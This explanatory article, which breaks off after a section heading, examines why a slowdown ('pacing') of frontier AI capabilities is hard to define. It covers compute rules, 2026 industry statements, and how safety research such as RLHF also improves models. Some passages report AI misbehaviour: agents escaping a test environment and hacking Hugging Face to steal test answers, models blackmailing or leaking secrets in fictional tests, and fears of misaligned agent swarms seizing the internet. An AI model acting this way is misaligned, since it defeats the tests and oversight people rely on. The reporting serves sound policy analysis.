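# Why a slowdown in AI capabilities is hard to define

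## What is a slowdown in AI capabilities, and who has called for one?

A slowdown in AI capabilities is a deliberate delay in when developers build AI models of a given capability. A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do or what its developer allows. A chatbot that could explain how to break into a bank's computers, but refuses, still has the capability. The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given time. The term also covers the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A pause is a slowdown in which some defined kind of development stops completely for a time. Since July 2026, people in the industry have mostly used a softer word, "pacing", which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier progress without necessarily stopping it.

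Over the same months, the heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that progress should slow down. They have not agreed on what would count as a slowdown. Some of the disagreement is political, but much of it comes from how companies make these models. The work has several stages and progress comes from several sources, so a limit on one stage or source does not restrict the others.

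### How companies make and use a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into word fragments called tokens, and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. The result depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

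In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers track improvement with the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity expresses the same measure as a number of equally likely choices. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. Predicting text well requires some knowledge of its subject, as when predicting the next line of a proof takes some grasp of mathematics, and most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage.

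A freshly pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The later stages, together called post-training, change that. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a simple test such as whether code runs correctly. Developers use this method to teach a model to solve hard problems, and also to refuse dangerous requests or admit that it doesn't know something.

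Inference means running a trained model. Every answer to a customer is inference, and so is much of the company's internal use of models to write code, grade other models and produce training material. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce the attempts it learns from. Inference also affects how capable a model is. Current models can work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when the developer lets them run for longer.

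All of this takes compute, or computing power. Engineers measure it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or by counting arithmetic operations. A single operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication, is a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

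where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that in practice gets through 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8.3 million hours for that, so 20,000 such chips would finish in about two and a half weeks. Inference leaves out the adjusting and costs only about 2 × N per token, which is tiny by comparison, until one multiplies it by the number of tokens that a company with hundreds of millions of users has to produce.

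More compute is the first of three sources of progress. A company can get it by buying more chips, waiting for better ones, or running the same ones for longer. For a decade, larger training runs have fairly reliably produced better models.

Better algorithms also improve AI capabilities. When researchers find a more efficient model design or a less wasteful training method, the same performance takes less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, and its gains multiply with the growth in compute. Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold in a year, and its methods improve so that each operation achieves what three did before. Its next model will be about as good as if compute had grown twelvefold with the old methods. If a government froze that company's compute, the threefold gain from better methods would remain.

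Companies also improve models through better data. They filter out bad text, pay experts to write worked solutions, have models generate new material, and build automatically graded practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Some researchers count this work under algorithms, since better data also gets more out of the same compute. Data still deserves separate mention for anyone drafting a limit, because a team cleaning up a data set doesn't need a new idea and may not need many chips.

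### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known early call for a slowdown, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", the model that OpenAI had released that same month. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

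The letter describes the pause as "merely a stepping back" from the race to ever-larger models, not a stop to research. Laboratories would spend the pause making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". This list expressly includes safety work, but its first item is accuracy, and most people would consider a more accurate model more capable. Even this fairly blunt request for a pause therefore allowed some capabilities work.

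It was also unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute addressed that complaint nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It named no threshold, and outsiders could not have confidently worked one out because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. On the same page, the institute also described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is yet another criterion, since a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one.

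Fortune (2023) also pointed out that the drafters had asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had drawn more than 30,000 signatures but that no pause had followed. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told the paper he had not expected the letter to stop executives, who he said had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a more drastic measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

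The next large appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July 2026, now lists 1,386 of them as signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers worried more about AI systems doing AI research than about the size of any one training run. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, each generation speeds up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They saw "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

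The signers made a modest request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which did not require any company to change its work immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also read the request as modest, calling its wording careful and "slightly vague". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

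The signers' personal comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI asked for a slowdown itself, not only preparation for one, writing that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if countries undertook it together. With such different views, the signers were unlikely to agree on a definition of a slowdown, and the drafters of the common text said that the tools for a slowdown did not exist yet.

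### 12 September 2026

Over the summer, two events intensified the debate. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

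Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

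Amodei thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the value of a slowdown depends on what people do with the time, and a delay that also held up safety research would defeat its purpose.

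The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
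3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei developed the speed limit idea further in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November.

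Amodei's September essay describes pacing in two ways, and a company could satisfy one without the other. Near the beginning he writes that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A little later he clarifies that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and means instead that companies take adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. A company whose models keep improving as fast as before has failed to pace by the first description, but may have succeeded by the second if its safety work kept up. Amodei probably means the slower pace as the way to get adequate time, which is a coherent argument, but anyone writing a rule would still have to decide which of the two to measure.

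Leaders of other AI companies responded within hours to the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, gives the timeline. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but that "the details need working through".

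As Berkowitz says, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, but their endorsements contain very little that anyone could check. The most definite promise came from Altman, who pledged to adopt the proposal for independent evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Evaluators can report on how fast a company is moving, but their presence doesn't slow it down.

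David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, replied late that night. He argued that if the companies believed what they were saying, they should pace the frontier without waiting for the government, and if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". According to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks also wrote that the companies are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it, and that they need neither a suspension of antitrust law nor a new approval regime.

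The standard reply is that a company that slows down first would lose ground to its rivals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That explains why they ask for coordination, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a company could still announce what it would do less of if its rivals did the same. Altman also told reporters a few days later that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

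Sacks's challenge also changed the subject of the debate again. The 2023 letter was about training runs beyond GPT-4, the July statement about automated AI development, and Amodei's essay about the rate at which capabilities improve. Sacks was talking about whether to build superintelligence at all. A company could meet any one of these standards and fail the others. Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether the executives agreed on what "slow" means.

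A rule to slow AI capabilities must specify what it limits, and there are five main candidates. It could restrict a list of activities that count as capabilities research. It could cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into research, while leaving the company free to serve its customers. It could limit the size of training runs, as the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023. It could limit what finished models can do, regardless of what went into making them. Or it could limit how much of the research AI systems do themselves, which is where the signers of July 2026 saw the danger.

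## Why can almost any work on a model be read as improving it?

Anyone who wants to restrict capabilities research has to be able to recognise it. People in the field usually contrast it with safety research, especially alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. This distinction is clearer for models than for projects. A model can be very capable and badly aligned, or weak and well behaved, but a single project can change both capability and alignment. Projects that seem unrelated to capabilities can also free up money or chips, or supply ideas, for capabilities research.

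A government could avoid the question by stopping all frontier development. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "red-lighting" and argues that an international agreement becomes harder to design if it must also allow alignment research. But most people who want a slowdown want to allow that research. Amodei's case for a slowdown depended on using the extra time to study the models.

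### Intention, method and effect

A project could count as capabilities research because of what the researcher wants, how the work is done, or what it does to AI models. These tests often give different results. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the problem in *Defining alignment research* (2024), and one reader of the post proposed defining research by its intention, so that alignment research is work mainly meant to make AI aligned and capabilities research is work mainly meant to make AI more capable. The reader thought motives were easier to judge than consequences, since people usually say what they are trying to do.

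Ngo answered with the awkward case of someone who designs a training run to produce a frontier model so that researchers can study it and make progress on alignment. This is alignment research if judged by its intention, and Ngo suspected that some of the people who scale up models at Anthropic see their work this way. But the method is ordinary large-scale training, and the effect makes it about as clear a case of capabilities work as one could find, because it produces a new frontier model.

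Motives can also be mixed. Ngo's example was Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Olah cares about alignment and is also fascinated by neural networks, and nobody can measure how much each motive contributes. If intention determines what counts as alignment research, someone could read all of Olah's papers and still not know whether they qualify. The reader replied that the definition was meant as advice to people choosing what to work on, and that grantmakers should judge a proposal by how useful it looked. The definition seems reasonable as advice, but it would be a poor basis for a rule, because a company could satisfy it by writing the right goal in a project plan.

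A test based on method avoids this, since an outsider can apply it by reading the work. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, needed such a test to count papers on AI safety. Its staff defined safety research as work that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". They labelled a sample of articles by hand and built a classifier to apply the definition to the rest. Research on robustness, explainability, monitoring or alignment with human intentions normally counts as safety research. A more efficient training algorithm normally doesn't, although better accuracy may also make a system more reliable. The staff say that no objective definition exists and that readers should treat their figures as estimates.

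Research that counts as safety work because of its methods can still produce better models. Explaining how a language model recalls earlier text is safety research by ETO's definition, but engineers can use the explanation to design a more efficient model, as a group at Stanford did in 2022.

The remaining option is to classify work by its effect on capabilities, which is what a slowdown is supposed to change. Dean and Larsen (2026) do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They count computing as "capabilities" if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the same work also improves safety. This test covers work that the other tests would miss. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run for customers may have no interest in advancing AI and may not be doing research, but the work frees chips for experiments.

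The drawback is that someone has to know the effect, usually in advance. Ngo thinks this is generally very difficult, because important research connects fields in ways that become clear only as the work proceeds. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars discovered laws that apply to objects on earth. Several lines of alignment research have already advanced capabilities or plausibly will, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, kept some of its theoretical work secret for this reason. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who expects alignment to be extremely hard may think that most existing safety research is useless or harmful, while someone more optimistic may welcome the same work.

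Ngo proposed replacing the two categories with a spectrum. He asked whether research deals with a model's average or worst behaviour, and whether it tries to make something work, to describe behaviour, or to understand the thinking inside the model. Making models bigger belongs at the capabilities end, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, at the alignment end. He thought most machine-learning research belongs at neither end, because it improves performance on some narrow task and won't generalise far.

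This is a more careful test based on method, and Ngo meant it for deciding which research to encourage. He called the exact placement of each field "inherently subjective". A later review of the post suggested further criteria, such as whether the work explains underlying mechanisms and whether it states its claims precisely, but agreed that a lot of research inevitably serves both alignment and capabilities. A regulator would face a more specific problem, because Ngo puts detailed study of a model's internal mechanisms close to the alignment end, and the Stanford group used that kind of research.

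### How safety training made a small model beat a large one

The best-known case of safety work making a model more useful came from OpenAI's Alignment team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started with GPT-3, which continued text fluently but often ignored what users asked for. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. They then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

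Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Since producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, the smaller model needed roughly 1/135 of the computation to write an answer of the same length. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

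It isn't obvious that this training raised the model's capabilities, meaning the best it can do. The raters judged answers to requests like those from OpenAI's customers, and a model does better on such requests if it follows instructions. The training made the models worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training. A reasonable interpretation is that GPT-3 already had most of the relevant knowledge and the training taught it to apply that knowledge to the request. The project slightly reduced capabilities as measured by the standard tests, but by the raters' preferences it improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. Anyone writing a rule based on effects would have to choose between these measures.

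Companies also came to use the technique to build models for other purposes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the reinforcement learning stage now teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistants. A safety team and a coding team may therefore use the same training software and benefit from the same improvements to it. A method that helps a model learn more from each human judgement in safety training would probably also help it learn more from each graded coding task.

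Some people see this overlap as an opportunity. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay written partly for capabilities researchers, gives examples of projects that advance both and suggests areas to work on. That may be a good way to interest more people in alignment, but during a slowdown these projects would be the hardest to classify.

### From explaining a model to designing a better one

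The Stanford project began with a weakness in state space models, an unusual type of language model. Nearly all well-known language models are Transformers, which use attention to compare each token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text means about four times as many comparisons. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary of the text so far, so the computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the length. Such models needed less computation on long texts but were worse at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why.

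They took their clue from interpretability research. Catherine Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had studied how Transformers learn from examples in their prompt and traced much of the ability to "induction heads". These parts of the model find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" a more likely prediction.

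Fu and colleagues turned this finding into a test. They gave small models a string of 30 random symbols in which a special marker appeared twice, the second time at the end. The model had to output the symbol that had followed the marker the first time. Guessing gave 5% accuracy, and a model with attention scored 100%. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. They did better on a related test, in which the model had to recall which value went with which key, but still scored below attention. The team concluded that state space models lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and the ability to compare tokens from different parts of the text.

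They designed a component, H3, to supply both. One part keeps a short record of the most recent tokens, another stores selected tokens for the rest of the text, and multiplications between the parts let the model check for matches. H3 scored 100% on the marker test. The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and compared their perplexity, where lower is better. The earlier state space models reached 24.9 and 24.0, H3 reached 21.0, and a Transformer reached 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer, reaching 19.6. The larger hybrids could also generate text 2.4 times faster than Transformers.

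So an explanation of how a model works led, within the same year, to a better design. The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Among models without attention, H3 improved perplexity by three points over the best earlier alternative. But when the team added two attention layers to that alternative, it reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid, so most of the hybrid's advantage may have come from those layers. The idea kept spreading among model designers. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, drew on both H3 and the work on induction heads. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this reached frontier models, because the leading companies publish little about their designs.

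### Tests, cheaper computing and customers

Developers can use tests to improve models, even though testing looks like the safest activity to permit during a slowdown because it only measures models that already exist. A test consists of tasks and a way to score the answers, which are also what reinforcement learning needs. A developer could train on the test questions directly, though this would ruin the test as a measurement. It could also have models write thousands of similar tasks and train on those, so that the model learns the skill without seeing the original questions. A company that does neither can still improve its models by trying ten training recipes and keeping the one that scores best on the test.

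This also applies to tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose evaluators write a hundred realistic research tasks to find out whether a model could speed up AI development. The test would give early warning of the ability that worried the signers of the July statement, but the same tasks would be excellent training material for a company that wanted its models to have that ability. Evaluators also need to know the most a model can do, so they look for the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance. These would work just as well for someone who wanted to use the model for research.

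A test can end up being used for something far from its original purpose. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers adopted it as a general measure of how good their models were at science. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA as half of its measure of capability, which it compared with safety.

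Scalable oversight has the same double use. Ngo cites an experiment in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Such critics can help people catch a model misbehaving, and they can also clean up the data for the next model. Ngo expects this cleanup to become important as AI output becomes too difficult for people to label unaided.

Infrastructure work has a more mechanical effect. As Dean and Larsen point out, a company's evaluations, coding agents and reinforcement learning attempts all run on inference, so cheaper inference makes all of them cheaper. Suppose the developer of the invented model from earlier, which has 200 billion parameters, runs reinforcement learning on a million tasks, with 64 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. The model has to write 1.28 trillion tokens, at about 4 × 10¹¹ operations each, which takes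 about 36 hours on 10,000 of the chips described earlier. Now suppose an engineer who wants to cut the cost of serving customers finds a way to get twice as many tokens out of each chip. The company can finish the same run in 18 hours, or give the model 128 attempts at each task in the original time. The next model will probably be better as a result, even though nobody has had a new idea about AI.

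Serving customers also produces usage data that can improve a model. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their training requests from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, who had been notified that the company might use their data. The team learned from those requests what people wanted, which it could not learn from public collections of language tasks. When the team trained GPT-3 on two such collections instead, raters clearly preferred InstructGPT. Dean and Larsen therefore separate out the part of customer-serving computing whose output later goes into training.

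Another indirect route is revenue, which pays for chips and researchers. It may well matter more than all the others combined, since a frontier company without customers would struggle to pay for its next training run. But a strict effect test can't work by itself, because if paying for research counts as advancing capabilities, so does the sales department's work, along with everything else the company does.

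### Can statistics separate safety from capabilities?

Arguments like these are easy to invent for almost any activity, so it would be useful to replace some of them with measurements. A team led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety tried to do that in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether safety benchmarks (standard tests) measure something separate from capabilities. "Safetywashing" means presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

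They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score. They put the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most from model to model. Each model's capabilities score was its value on this combination. The combination accounted for about 71% of all the variation, so models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the others.

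The team next calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They then did the same with training compute in place of the capabilities score. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and the team regarded anything below 0.40 as low. The table below gives some of the results, and a higher benchmark score in it always means a safer model.

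| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 0.78 | 0.77 |
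| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks mostly followed capabilities. A company could raise its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, and then announce an improvement in safety. Scores for bias and resistance to jailbreaks were largely independent of capabilities, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge. Ren and colleagues noticed that scores rose with capability on tests of what a model knows about ethics, but not on tests of how it tends to behave. They warned against relying on that distinction without measuring, because verbal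 arguments had been a poor guide to which benchmarks were independent of capabilities.

Even the choice of formula can decide the matter. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a simple right-or-wrong question it is the sum of two terms:

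Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and whose stated confidence is always 60% is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model for which both figures are 90%. The first term is therefore zero for each. But the second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, so the stronger model gets a better "calibration" score because it is right more often. Across chat models, the correlation between the Brier score and accuracy was 0.96. It fell to 0.20 when the team used only the square root of the first term.

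Such correlations are a poor basis for classifying research. TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81, for example, doesn't show that all work on truthfulness is capabilities research. The study compared finished models with each other, but a rule about research has to depend on what a particular project changed. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but teaching a child to read doesn't make their feet grow. With language models, the common cause is probably money and computing power, since a company that can afford a huge pretraining run can usually afford careful post-training as well. The correlation for TruthfulQA would be much the same even if some of those companies had a training method that improved only truthfulness.

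A low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a project won't improve them. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. Even if it had, no one could have predicted from a score that Stanford researchers would borrow the idea of induction heads.

One way to find out what a method does is to measure a single model's safety and capabilities before and after applying it. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work, and say that the Brier score may isolate calibration properly when researchers compare techniques on the same model. But they object that people stop following such norms. Once a safety benchmark becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to improve their scores by any means, including using a more capable model. An auditor with access to a company could enforce the comparison, which would answer part of this objection,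 but the comparison would still capture only the method's direct effect on that one model. For InstructGPT, it would have shown happier raters and slightly worse test results, but not the later uses of the same training method.

Newer studies have mostly weakened the case for a stable statistical link between safety and general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models working as agents chose unsafe actions, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the two. It measured general ability with LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. About a year earlier, Ren and colleagues had included an older version of the same leaderboard among their *safety* benchmarks, as a test of alignment with human preferences.

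*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found safety scores from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored slightly lower than the company's V3.2 without such reasoning, but one pair of models is weak evidence. The definition of a safe answer is also changing. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers used to treat a refusal as the safe answer to a harmful question, but some now also want the answer to be helpful, for instance by explaining why the model can't comply. That is probably a better description of good behaviour, and it makes measured safety depend more on capability.

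The most careful follow-up shows that these correlations can change greatly with the scoring method and the number of models tested. Wang and colleagues ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides which were unsafe. When the researchers scored the models on both safe and unsafe records, the results had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge. When they counted only how well the models recognised the safe records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 when they had tested just nine models.

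Other patterns also faded as Wang and colleagues added models. More capable models at first seemed more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour across 21 models. With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, and it was unclear from the data whether the link had really weakened. Models of similar ability from different companies often behaved differently, which suggests that the developer's choices matter. Wang and colleagues add that "none of this is causal". A regulator could use such studies to expose a misleading safety claim, but would be unwise to use them to sort research projects.

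### Why a difference of degree may be enough

The categories are still useful, because although almost every activity at an AI company affects capabilities, the effects differ enormously in size. Training the next frontier model on 20,000 chips has a large and direct effect. Running a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons has a tiny and indirect one, by keeping the product on the market and the revenue coming in. A rule that limited the training run and ignored the classifier would slow progress, even though there is no sharp boundary between the two.

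Dean and Larsen defend their rules while admitting that they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities work. They think the exact definition matters little, provided that a company can't use computing outside the limit in ways that greatly affect capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a detailed classification in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, but they also think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one. They would rather limit some harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up progress, and they treat activities that use little computing power as negligible.

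Hungry Hungry Hippos is a useful check on that last assumption. By the usual rule of thumb, training one of its 125-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 26 hours on a single chip of the kind described earlier. The hypothetical frontier run from the previous section would take 320,000 times as many operations. So a valuable idea can be discovered with very little computing. But a company would be reckless to build a frontier model around a result from such small experiments. It would first test the idea at larger and larger sizes, as Fu and colleagues began to do with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the later tests would use enough computing for a limit to apply. The assumption therefore seems sound for most ideas, as long as testing them at scale still takes a lot of computing. It is weaker for improvements that don't need such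 tests. Carlsmith also warns that progress in algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips are, and that it makes any computing that escapes a limit more powerful.

Small effects can also add up. Thirty-five successive 2% improvements in inference efficiency double the output of every chip, though each one looks too minor to regulate. A company with a few hundred engineers might take a long time to find that many, but one with thousands of AI agents working on the problem might find them quickly.

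Finally, a project's label doesn't reliably indicate how much it will affect capabilities. RLHF came from an alignment team and increased the usefulness of language models more than most capabilities research does. Much ordinary product work, which Ngo places outside both categories, has almost no effect on frontier capabilities. A rule based on the size of the effect would therefore restrict some safety research and exempt much commercial work. If the rule also treated doubtful cases as capabilities work, as Westover and Sheffield recommend, a safety team with a promising new training method might have to compete with the company's capabilities researchers for a limited supply of chips.

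## Can a rule list the activities that count as capabilities research?

On 17 November 2026, Westover and Sheffield published a definition of "capabilities activities" that a law or a voluntary commitment could adopt. It classifies uses of compute rather than people or projects. Someone has to decide whether the company used each batch of chip-hours for capabilities activities, and the company has to keep the total for those activities below a limit. This avoids one absurd result of a strict effect test, which would count a sales department as capabilities research because it pays for research, even though it uses hardly any chips.

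On the same day, Dean and Larsen published a proposal for moving compute away from capabilities work. Its Supplement C also covers how to define that work. Larsen had commented on drafts of the other definition. Both proposals lean towards counting doubtful cases as capabilities work.

Companies will need a definition of capabilities research even before anyone limits them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants every frontier company to report such figures, with separate entries for AI research, safety research and outside customers. If one company counts its work on coding agents as research and another counts it as product work, their figures will not be comparable.

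### Three requirements, and a simple definition that meets them

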